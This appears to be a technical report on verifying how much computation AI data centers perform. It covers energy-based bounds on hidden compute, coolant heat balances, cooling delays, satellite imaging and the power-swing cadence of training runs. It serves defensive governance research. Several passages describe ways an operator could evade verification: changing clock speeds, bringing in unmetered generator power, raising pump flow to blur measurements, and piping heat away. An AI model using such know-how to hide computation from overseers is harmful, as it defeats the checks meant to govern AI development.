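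| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 100%, the chip has no time for hidden work and β is zero.

In the 42% case, the declared work averages 131 × 10¹² operations per second. Saving 1.09 pJ on each operation frees 143 W, and keeping the overhead low frees another 41 W. At 0.51 pJ per operation, the total of 184 W is enough for about 361 × 10¹² hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

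β can exceed 1 because it measures capacity in the declared format, while the hidden work can use a faster one. An A100 performs 8-bit integer operations at up to twice its 16-bit rate. With 58% of its time free, it could perform as many of them as the 16-bit operations it would complete in 116% of the period. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit floating point, the worst case would be 0.66.

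### Checks and assumptions that lower β

The researchers then added restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. Some would require the verifier to do or observe something, while others are assumptions about the operator, which no measurement in the study enforces.

| What the verifier adds | What changes | Worst-case β | Capability or assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the declared work's number format | Starting point | 1.16 | Capability |
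| Re-running declared work at a known clock speed | Uncertainty in declared energy falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 | Capability, but not yet available |
| Hidden work resembles two tested workloads | r_hidden rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | Assumption |
| The chip is never cold | ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | Assumption |

Even the starting point requires more than meter readings. The verifier also has to confirm that the declared work ran, and that it ran in the declared format. If the operator invented the declaration, undeclared computation could use the machine's entire capacity.

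Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier might check declared training by re-running parts of it. The operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. The verifier picks some at random, repeats the training between each one and the next saved checkpoint on its own secure chips, and compares the results.

A verifier can confirm the declared results without confirming how much computation went into them. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code containing calculations that it never performed. A verifier can look for duplicate submissions, but Baker and colleagues expect unperformed calculations to be harder to catch.

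By re-running the work with the same data and code, the verifier can also measure its energy use. The remaining uncertainty in that measurement comes from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assumed a slightly larger gap of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. If the hardware differed by 0.2 pJ per operation, as it might with chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54. If the hardware matched perfectly, β would still be 0.26, entirely because the overhead is uncertain.

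**Assuming what the hidden work is.** The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which is useless to a cheating operator. So the researchers also measured a more realistic workload, a block of the open language model Pythia-6.9B running in 8-bit format on real text. The two configurations they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation. Assuming 2.53 pJ, the lower end of the margin for the less energy-intensive configuration, reduces β from 0.34 to 0.071.

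This is the largest proportional reduction in the table, and it depends on two configurations of one block. The researchers don't claim that all useful work uses as much as 2.53 pJ, and it probably doesn't. In their tests, 16-bit multiplication of realistic numbers used at most 2.19 pJ, even with idle power included. If an operator's engineers found a way to do useful hidden work with half of 2.53 pJ, β would double to about 0.14.

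The assumption would also have a large effect without any re-running. Using 2.53 pJ in the formula, with the other A100 values unchanged, gives a β of about 0.40.

A more modest assumption is that the hidden work uses 16-bit floating point, because training a frontier model in 8-bit integers isn't practical. This gives 0.66 without re-running and 0.23 with it. The assumption makes sense for an A100, but a hidden training run on newer chips could use FP8.

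The lowest overhead reading came from a cold chip, one that had not yet loaded any software. A chip doing declared and hidden work must have loaded software, so the researchers dropped the cold readings, and β fell to 0.059. Assuming the chip is warm is the safest of the assumptions but also the least powerful, since it only reduces the original 1.16 to 1.12.

When β is 0.059, about 70% of what remains comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead directly with a trusted instrument, β would fall to about 0.03.

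### The unobserved clock

The figure of 0.34 holds only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Clock speed affects voltage, and therefore energy per operation, so the verifier's measurement applies only to the clock speed used in the re-run.

Operators can easily change this setting. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), GPU users can request a clock frequency but can't set the voltage directly. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also requests frequencies on H100s and GB200s and lets the hardware manage voltage.

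*GreenLLM* (2025) found that as the clock speed of A100s running a language model rose, the energy needed for the same work first fell and then rose. At low speeds the job takes longer, so the chip uses more energy on idle power, while at high speeds the higher voltage increases energy use.

With the assumed voltage factor of 1.5, declared work that uses 2.19 pJ per operation at the highest voltage would use 1.46 pJ at the lowest. If the verifier can't tell which voltage applies, the formula gives a β of 0.98. Kimpson, Baker and Graham likewise conclude that re-running the work leaves β at about 1 when the clock is unobserved, so the verifier gains little from it.

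They suggest three ways to establish the chips' clock speed. The chip could provide a tamper-resistant record of its speed, the facility could lock its chips to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the switching circuits' radio emissions, whose frequency reveals the speed. None of these methods is ready for verification use.

### How far the results reach

All the measurements come from A100s in one cluster, running one version of Nvidia's driver. The formula applies to other chips, but with different values. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* found that a B200 runs FP4 four times as fast as BF16, which would make γ 4 instead of 2. If the other values stayed the same, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to 1.56. An even faster format could raise it only to about 2.4, because energy rather than time would then limit the hidden work.

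The energy readings came from the A100's own counter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it, so the researchers used the 5% tolerance of much older chips. An external meter would have its own errors and add uncertainty about conversion losses and cooling. Each additional 10 W of uncertainty about overhead per chip would raise the 0.34 figure by about 0.06.

The chip's clock speed stayed within about 3% of its middle value in the main tests. An operator who can choose any clock speed might be able to vary the energy per declared operation more widely, and perhaps run hidden operations using less energy for each. The worst case could then exceed 1.16.

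In other respects, 1.16 is probably too high. It assumes the lowest energy use for declared work, overhead and hidden work, and a real chip may not be able to achieve all three at once. It also relies on Nvidia's published peak rates. In the researchers' own tests, the A100 ran 8-bit operations only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit ones, and using the measured rates reduces β to 0.91. An experiment demonstrated at least 0.41 machines of ambiguity, so under the study's assumptions the true worst case for these chips is between 0.41 and 1.16.

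Nobody has worked out β for a group of chips behind one meter, which is the biggest gap. Suppose two A100s share a meter, and the operator declares that one is fully busy and the other idle. If each chip had its own meter, the busy one would have no time for hidden work, and the idle one could hide work only within the uncertainty in its overhead. β would then be 0.26 for the idle chip, or 0.13 for the pair.

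With a shared meter, energy savings on the busy chip could offset the energy used by hidden work on the idle one. Treating the pair as a single machine with h at 50% gives a β of 1.0. A full calculation would have to account for every way the operator could divide the work among thousands of chips, and for their shared cooling and power supplies.

### What β could mean at a large site

To illustrate, we can apply the A100 figures to two much larger sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, estimates that Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s.

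An H100 has a dense 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 30 days, Colossus 2 would have a capacity of 1.1 million × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds, or about 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Horinger's would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶.

| β | Hidden operations in 30 days, Colossus 2 | Hidden operations in 30 days, Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.34 | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.071 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
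| 0.059 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

These figures assume that β is the same for other chips and for whole sites, which nobody has shown. They also assume that the operator could use the whole site for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a data center doesn't always run at full capacity and may divide its chips among many jobs and customers. Some of the hidden operations would also be in 8-bit formats and may not count toward a threshold set in FLOP.

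At Colossus 2, an operator could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations within a month even at the lowest β. At Horinger, the verifier could rule out a hidden run of that size if β were 0.34, but could not rule out one of 10²⁵ operations even if β were 0.059.

Because β is a fraction of capacity, the amount of computation an operator could hide grows with the size of the site and the length of the period, while a legal threshold stays fixed. With a β of 0.34, a verifier could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations in a month only at sites smaller than about 113,000 H100-equivalents. For a run spread over a year, the limit would be about 9,000.

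## What does the heat leaving the building add?

The undeclared-compute bound, β, holds only if the meter records all the electricity the chips use. An operator with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator could run extra work without changing the reading. But nearly all the electricity a chip draws becomes heat, which the operator has to remove to keep the chips from overheating. Measuring that heat gives the verifier a second estimate of the energy used that doesn't depend on the electricity meter.

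### The heat balance

In a liquid-cooled data center, coolant flows past the chips, warms up and flows out again. The heat it removes is

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat in watts, ṁ is the mass of coolant flowing per second, and ΔT is the rise in its temperature. The specific heat, c, is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of coolant by one kelvin (K), the same size as a degree Celsius. For water, c is about 4,186 joules. Removing 1 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 K therefore takes 1,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 24 kg of water per second.

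The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee produces between 8 and 28 MW of heat. According to Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a mixture of glycol and water carries heat from the computer cabinets to a loop of pure water, which flows at 113 to 412 kg per second. That loop passes the heat to a third one, which leads to cooling towers. Sensors recorded flows and temperatures every ten minutes throughout 2023.

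A verifier would do better to measure the loop that carries pure water. Glycol in a half-and-half mixture lowers the specific heat by about a fifth, so using the specific heat of water would overstate the heat by more than a fifth. Frontier's published data list the mixture as 50% but don't specify whether that is by weight or by volume.

The measurement takes a flow meter and two thermometers, and each adds some error. If the errors are independent, they combine as

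error in Q = √[(error in ṁ)² + (error in ΔT)²]

with each error expressed as a fraction of the quantity itself. *iDataCool* (2013), which describes a small cluster cooled with hot water, gives an accuracy of 1% for its ultrasonic flow meter and about 10% for its simpler ones. The water there warmed by about 5 K. The table assumes that each thermometer has an error of 0.1 K, which makes 0.14 K for the difference between them.

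| Flow meter error | Error in heat, 10 K rise | Error in heat, 5 K rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.4% |

At a 150 MW site, a 1.7% error is about 2.6 MW, close to the capacity of one of Meta's 60 main switchboards. Electricity billing meters are usually accurate to 0.5% or better, so a heat balance is better at catching large omissions than at refining the energy total. Measuring for longer wouldn't correct a flow meter that always reads 1% low.

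The operator also controls the pumps, and a faster flow means a smaller temperature rise. Frontier's pumps moved about 200 kg of water per second from November to April and 350 to 400 kg from May to October. At 9 MW of heat, the water would warm by almost 11 K in winter but only 5 to 6 K in summer, so the same thermometer error would be twice as large a percentage of the summer rise. Jadhav and Liu calculated that the normal flow was 2.9 times the minimum needed for safe temperatures, so an operator who pumped extra water to make the verifier's measurement less accurate might not look unusual.

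Heat is much harder to measure when it leaves in air than in water. Removing 1 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 K takes about 100 kg of air per second, or more than 80 cubic meters, usually spread over many fans and vents. Meta's 150 MW site releases its heat into air. Ardestani and colleagues describe a building with no chilled-water supply, where liquid carries heat from the GB200 chips to neighboring cooling racks that release it into the air. A verifier could put flow meters on the liquid loops, but each compute rack would need its own meter.

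The water used by cooling towers provides one more rough check, because the towers remove heat mainly by evaporating water. If evaporation removed all of the heat, each megawatt would evaporate about 35 tonnes of water a day. The actual amount depends on the weather, since a tower also removes some heat by warming the air.

### Power that bypasses the meter

If the electricity meters show 100 MW and the coolant removes 115 MW for a whole day, at least 15 MW must be entering by another route. Outsiders may already be able to see that source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus data center in Memphis by April 2025, although its permits covered only 15. A complete heat measurement would include the electricity from such turbines, which a meter at the grid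 connection would miss.

Honest sites can also be out of balance in the other direction, with less measured heat than metered electricity. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) describes a cluster at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany in which liquid cooled every component, including the power supplies, and insulation kept heat from escaping into the room. The water still carried away heat equal to about 90% of the metered electricity.

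The gap at Frontier was larger. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports averages of about 12 MW of computing power and about 9 MW of heat in the water. Some of the missing quarter may be heat that escaped into the room or came from equipment outside the water loop, and some may be sensor error.

An operator could use a gap like this to hide unmetered power. If the water normally carries 90% of the heat and an operator with a metered load of 100 MW secretly adds 10 MW, the water will carry 99 MW. A verifier who expected heat to equal electricity would see the heat reading nearly match the metered load. At Frontier's ratio of 75%, the operator could add 33 MW before the two readings matched.

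The verifier therefore has to measure each site's normal ratio while inspectors are sure that nothing hidden is running, and then watch for increases. This is easier at a well-insulated site. At the Leibniz cluster, the ratio didn't worsen when the incoming water was warmer. In *iDataCool*, the water's temperature rise shrank somewhat as the system ran hotter, because more heat leaked into the surroundings, so the normal ratio there would depend on the water temperature.

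The verifier also has to count heat from the cooling equipment. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 coolant distribution units at Frontier that draw an average of 8.7 kW each, or about 218 kW in total. Some of that power warms the coolant.

An operator who knew about the heat measurement would have to hide the cooling as well as the power cable. Wasil and colleagues mention pumping heat into a large body of water as a way to conceal a data center from remote sensing, and the same method could carry heat past a verifier's flow meter. But removing 10 MW of heat with a 10 K rise in water temperature takes about 240 kg of water per second, which would need a pipe roughly 40 cm wide. Inspectors should find the pipe easier to spot than a cable.

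Even a perfect heat measurement would not reduce β. The electricity an operation uses all becomes heat, so the number format and data values affect both readings equally. When the heat and electricity readings agree, the verifier has more reason to trust the energy total, but still has to convert it into operations.

### Why cooling data are slow

Large training runs make power draw rise and fall about once a second, but the measured coolant temperature barely changes in response because the metal and water between the chip and the thermometer take time to warm up and cool down. Engineers describe this delay with a time constant, τ. After a sudden change in power, the temperature gets 63% of the way to its new level in τ seconds and 95% of the way in 3τ seconds.

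If the power swings at frequency f, the delay shrinks the temperature swing by a factor of √[1 + (2πfτ)²]. For a time constant τ of 60 seconds and a power swing that repeats once a second, the factor is 377.

Suppose a hall's draw moves smoothly between 6 and 10 MW, and the coolant warms by an average of 10 K. If the draw changed very slowly, the temperature rise would vary between 7.5 and 12.5 K. If it completed a full swing every second, the rise would vary by only 0.013 K, far less than the error of an ordinary thermometer. Slower changes come through much better:

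| Time for one full swing | Share of the swing left in the temperature (τ = 60 s) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 2.7% |
| 1 minute | 16% |
| 10 minutes | 85% |
| 1 hour | 99% |
| 1 day | Almost 100% |

A time constant of 60 seconds is plausible for a single rack. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (Sunkara, 2026) simulates liquid-cooled racks using figures from manufacturers' data sheets, which imply a time constant of about 87 seconds at the lowest coolant flow and 8 seconds at the highest. Even at 8 seconds, a one-second swing would shrink about 50-fold. The delay grows farther from the chips, and Jadhav and Liu write that cooling loops at machines like Frontier take minutes to respond.

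Cooling controls also create temperature changes of their own. Sunkara estimates that a typical controller takes 30 to 50 seconds to detect a temperature rise and move a valve. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulates a sudden change in computing load at midnight. The fans briefly overcooled the water, and the supply temperature took up to seven minutes to return to within 0.1 K of its target. A verifier who measured only the water leaving the racks could mistake this disturbance for a change in the heat from the chips. Measuring the incoming water as well would avoid most of the error.

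Cooling data can still show when long jobs start and stop. According to Sunkara, a training job on A100s raises each chip's draw from about 80 W to around 400 W within 8 to 12 seconds, and such jobs run for hours or days. With a 60-second time constant, the coolant temperature would reflect most of that change within three minutes, and the verifier could compare the time of the rise with the declared start time. Shorter events, such as the burst of power lasting about ten seconds that saving a checkpoint can cause, would mostly be lost. The temperature would rise only about 15% as much as it would if the higher power continued.

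The daily rise and fall in user demand would also remain visible. But an electricity meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes records all these slow changes too, so the heat data mainly confirm their timing.

### Cooling electricity and the weather

The electricity used by cooling equipment is easier to measure than the heat the equipment removes, but it is a poor substitute for that heat. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared heat from the computers with electricity for cooling at Marconi100, an Italian supercomputer. The correlation was only 0.224, which means that computing heat explained about 5% of the variation in cooling electricity.

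Ngwerume and colleagues modeled how much electricity cooling uses for a given amount of computing heat. A model that assumed a fixed ratio between the two was wrong by an average of 96 kW. They reduced the error to 24 kW by including the outdoor temperature, the heat stored in the building, and equipment that switches on and off in stages. But a verifier would have to work backwards from cooling electricity to computing heat, which is harder because a range of heat levels can lead to the same equipment setting.

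Air cooling depends mainly on the outdoor temperature, while an evaporative tower depends on the wet-bulb temperature. This is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth, and it is higher in humid air. In their model of Frontier, Jadhav and Liu assume that the towers can cool water to 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature.

When that isn't cold enough, a site may switch on chillers, which work like refrigerators and use much more electricity. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes this arrangement at Summit, another Oak Ridge supercomputer. Summit needed chilled water for only about 20% of the year, mainly in hot and humid months.

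Ardestani and colleagues plotted the highest one-minute load at one main switchboard for each day from January to October 2025 and found that Meta's mechanical load also peaked in summer. The 300 kW that Meta had set aside for this load could power about 310 GB200 chips at their original limit of 960 W. If the verifier metered power only at the switchboard, it could mistake hidden work of that size for cooling.

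Operators usually measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites a 2023 average of 1.14 for specialized AI data centers, compared with 1.43 for all US data centers. At 1.14, overhead accounts for about 12% of the site's electricity.

PUE can also mislead because it counts fans inside servers as computing equipment. In *Cooling Matters* (2025), air-cooled H100 servers drew an average of 6.2 kW, while liquid-cooled ones drew 5.2 kW for the same workloads. Most of the difference came from the fans. A verifier who metered the rack without knowing how the servers were cooled could mistake that extra kilowatt for computation.

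Overhead is more predictable when a site has detailed records. Jadhav and Liu used a year of data from Frontier to train a model that predicted the power used by cooling and other supporting equipment with an average error of 0.026 MW. That is about 0.2% of the average power used for computing, so a similar model could remove much of a verifier's uncertainty about overhead. However, the Frontier model's inputs included the site's own readings of the power used for computing, coolant flow and temperature. The model was also tested on data from the same year as its training data, so it might do worse after a change in equipment or an unusual summer.

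### Estimates from aerial and satellite images

A verifier without access to a site can also get some idea of its size from its cooling equipment. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that most have rows of fans on the roof or beside the building, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate power from these images. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate the cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then divide this capacity by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies.

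At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Its estimate was similarly close at the other site with a known cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had only indirect figures for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of those figures.

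Those comparisons may make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the model's estimate about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

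Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building that size. Some Amazon data centers have no obvious external fans, although each can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

Counting cooling equipment shows how much heat a site could remove, but a half-empty building can have the same fans as a full one. Satellite images sometimes show that the equipment is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* identifies two buildings at that Meta site as operational partly from colored streaks on the cooling fans. The streaks appear because satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between. They show that the fans are turning, but analysts can't use them to measure the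 load.

Thermal cameras can detect the heat more directly. In December 2025, the thermal-imaging company SatVu released a 3.5-meter-resolution satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). It shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a site that uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu suggests using such images to see which parts of a site are active and whether an operator's capacity claim is plausible.

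Those judgments are much easier than estimating megawatts. A thermal camera records surface temperatures, while most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. Sun and wind also change how warm the surfaces are. *Energy dataset of Frontier supercomputer for waste heat recovery* reports that Frontier's waste heat leaves the machine at only 30 to 38 °C. On a summer afternoon, some of its cooling equipment might therefore be no warmer than a sunlit roof.

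SatVu launched another thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for future research. More frequent images would help establish when a site is active. But estimating the size of a training run requires knowing the energy used over weeks or months, and each image captures only a moment.

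## Why does large-scale training make power draw rise and fall in step?

In each training step, the chips calculate at close to full power and then wait for data from one another. Thousands of them wait at the same time, so the whole site's power draw falls when they wait and rises when they resume calculating. A fast electricity meter can record these swings, but coolant temperatures respond too slowly to show them. The depth and frequency of the swings depend on the model, the software and the cluster, and published figures for the frequency differ by more than a factor of ten.

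### One training step

Large training runs usually use many copies of the model. Each copy processes different data, but all must start every step with identical parameters. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how a step proceeds.

| Stage | What the chips do | What usually limits the speed | Chip power |
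|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Run the model on a batch of data | Arithmetic | Close to the maximum |
| Backward pass | Calculate gradients, which show how each parameter should change | Arithmetic | High but less steady |
| Gradient exchange | Combine the gradients from all the copies | Network | Much lower, sometimes near idle |
| Parameter update | Adjust every parameter | Memory | Lower than in the first two stages |

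The update is short. Adjusting a parameter takes only a few operations, so the chips spend most of that time moving data.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded these stages in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), measuring each chip's power ten times a second. The forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power, while the backward pass lasted longer and varied more in power. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which is also why the six-FLOP rule counts twice as much arithmetic for the backward pass.

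Chips can exchange some gradients while still calculating others in the backward pass. This overlap saves time and keeps power high, so power dips only during the communication that remains after the calculations finish. Choukse and colleagues write that most training runs still have a significant wait at the end of each step. Copies of the model that didn't wait for one another would avoid the dip, but the model might learn less well.

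### From one chip to a whole site

Suppose that each of 16,384 H100s draws 210 W less (30% of its maximum power) during the exchange. If they all drop together, the total falls by 3.4 MW. If each chip drops at a random time, most of the changes cancel out. The variation in the total then grows with the square root of the number of chips, so it is about 128 × 210 W, or 27 kW.

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues tested this at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on 2 to 16 servers, each with four H100 chips. The standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, so going from 2 to 16 servers would increase it about eightfold. If the servers had varied independently, the increase would have been less than threefold. Some of the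 shared variation came from slower events, such as start-up, and the largest test used 64 chips, far fewer than a large training run uses.

Chips in a large cluster reach peak power at slightly different times. Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks in different racks were milliseconds apart, even in synchronous training. A 10-millisecond difference is only 1% of a one-second cycle, so the peaks still add up. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes the same change in power spreading from the racks to the distribution units, the substation and the grid connection.

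Because every chip waits for the slowest one, a local problem slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which overheated chips, congested network links and overloaded processors reduced training speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. Each step takes longer during such a slowdown, so the iteration cadence, the rate at which the run repeats its cycle, drifts even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

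### Start-up, checkpoints and failures

Some changes in power happen much less often than training steps. When a job starts, the chips load software, data and a saved copy of the model before training begins. In the 70-billion-parameter test, power took about three minutes to build up. Wang and colleagues usually saw two flat power levels during start-up, followed by the repeating cycle of training.

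Saving a checkpoint interrupts that cycle. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, most calculation stopped during a save, and power fell to roughly the level of a nearly idle chip with its software loaded. Saving a checkpoint every few hundred steps would therefore add a second, slower rhythm in power draw.

Training programs also pause to evaluate the model. Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers and measured power swings between about 12 kW and 48 kW. The largest swings came when the model generated test images for evaluation, not during ordinary training steps. A verifier could easily mistake these swings for the step cycle.

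If a chip or network link fails, the other chips can't finish the step. The job may stop and restart from its last checkpoint, which makes power fall sharply, stay low while the checkpoint loads, and then rise again. A planned shutdown starts with the same fall, but the job doesn't restart.

### How large are the swings?

Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, reports sudden power fluctuations of tens of megawatts across the data center. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the paper attributes these to chips waiting for checkpoints or communication to finish, and to whole jobs starting or stopping.

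The ordinary step cycle probably didn't cause the largest of these fluctuations. At 700 W each, 16,384 H100s draw 11.5 MW. A 30% drop during communication would be 3.4 MW, and even an 80% drop would be only 9.2 MW. Vercellino and colleagues cite a rating of 10.2 kW for a server, which normally holds eight H100s, so all the servers in the run would draw at most about 21 MW. A change of tens of megawatts therefore looks more like an entire job starting or stopping, perhaps together with other work in the building.

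Later accounts describe larger swings:

- Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large production job on H100 racks, with repeated drops from near the maximum to much lower levels. They write that swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs.
- Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives the same range for the company's own cloud.
- Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, interviewed more than three dozen power experts. One of them, the head of a company that builds local power systems, said that half the load of a one-gigawatt data center can disappear and return every few seconds.

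Malik also reports cracked gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis, and batteries elsewhere that needed replacing within months or even weeks. This damage is good evidence that the swings reach equipment outside the racks. But the accounts from Oracle and Malik don't include recordings that would let a verifier calculate the size and timing of the swings. Some of the people Malik interviewed also sell equipment that reduces the swings.

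How far each chip's power drops is also uncertain. Choukse and colleagues write that it can fall close to the idle level during communication, and *EasyRider* (2026) gives a drop of 80% for an H100. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) assume an average drop of 30%. The lower figure could apply to runs where the chips keep doing some calculations while exchanging data.

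At Meta's 150 MW site, the GB200 chips can draw about 80 MW in total. If one job used all of them, a 30% drop would remove about 24 MW, or 16% of the site's capacity, and an 80% drop would remove about 64 MW, or 43%. Ardestani and colleagues considered the swings serious enough to develop software to suppress them.

### The Ko and Zhu model

Ko and Zhu built their model to study how data centers might disturb the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues later used it to simulate the power data for testing their training detector, so the detector's test results depend on the model's assumptions.

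In the model, power alternates between a high level during computation and a lower one during communication.

| Quantity | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
| Share of each step spent computing | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in power between phases | 30% | 80% |
| Typical variation in step length | 10% | 10% |

Ko and Zhu chose the training cadence because grid-monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. They took the share of time spent computing from studies of GPUs, and the 30% drop from earlier work on data-center power use. They also assumed that one large run accounts for 90% of the AI load, which they call an educated estimate.

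For lack of recordings from a comparable data center, the model was checked by comparing the shape of its output with published traces. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta were also asked to review it, and they found its behavior consistent with their own experience. These checks support the general pattern of high and low phases, but they don't establish how often the power swings in real training runs fall between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz.

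The model also shows how the length of the pause affects a meter's view of the cycle. If D is the drop as a fraction of peak power and d is the share of the step spent computing, the part of the wave that repeats once per step has an amplitude of

A = (2D / π) × sin(πd)

The amplitude, A, is the distance from the average to the top of the swing. With a 30% drop, A is 19% of peak power when computing fills 55% of the step, and 11% when it fills 80%. If better software cut the pause to 5% of the step, A would be 3%. An operator could make this change just to train faster, but it would also make the run harder to detect.

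### How long does a step take?

Other researchers report much slower cycles. Ko, Zhu and Shim (2025), in *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor*, show a GPU power trace with a main cycle of about 0.05 Hz, or one every 20 seconds, and smaller fluctuations at about 0.15 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for large training jobs. In the production job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, but they add that some jobs have cycles lasting tens of seconds.

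We can check these ranges by calculating the length of a step from the amount of arithmetic it needs:

step time = (6 × parameters × tokens per batch) / (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

The rate per chip is an average over the whole step, so it already includes the pauses.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's paper confirms the number of parameters and the use of up to 16,384 H100s. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, lists the other inputs from a slide presented by Meta's Pavan Balaji: 16 million tokens per batch and 400 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip. The calculation is

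(6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁶) / (16,384 × 400 × 10¹²) = 5.9 seconds

The cadence was therefore about 0.17 Hz, a third of the lowest value in the Ko and Zhu model. The next table shows the same calculation for Meta's other training configurations and for two hypothetical runs on its newer cluster. The hypothetical runs use all 83,000 GB200s at 40% of their peak dense 16-bit throughput.

| Run with a 405-billion-parameter model | Tokens per batch | Step time | Cadence |
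|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 H100s | 16 million | 11.0 s | 0.09 Hz |
| 16,384 H100s | 16 million | 5.9 s | 0.17 Hz |
| 16,384 H100s, probably for long texts | 16 million | At least 6.2 s | At most 0.16 Hz |
| 83,000 GB200s (hypothetical) | 16 million | 0.47 s | 2.1 Hz |
| 83,000 GB200s (hypothetical) | 64 million | 1.9 s | 0.53 Hz |

The third row is a minimum because the six-FLOP rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. The amount left out grows as texts get longer.

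So the same model could have a cadence from 0.09 to 2.1 Hz, depending on the cluster and batch size. Faster clusters shorten the step, while bigger models and batches lengthen it. A cadence of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz is plausible for some large runs, but a verifier shouldn't assume that every run falls within that range.

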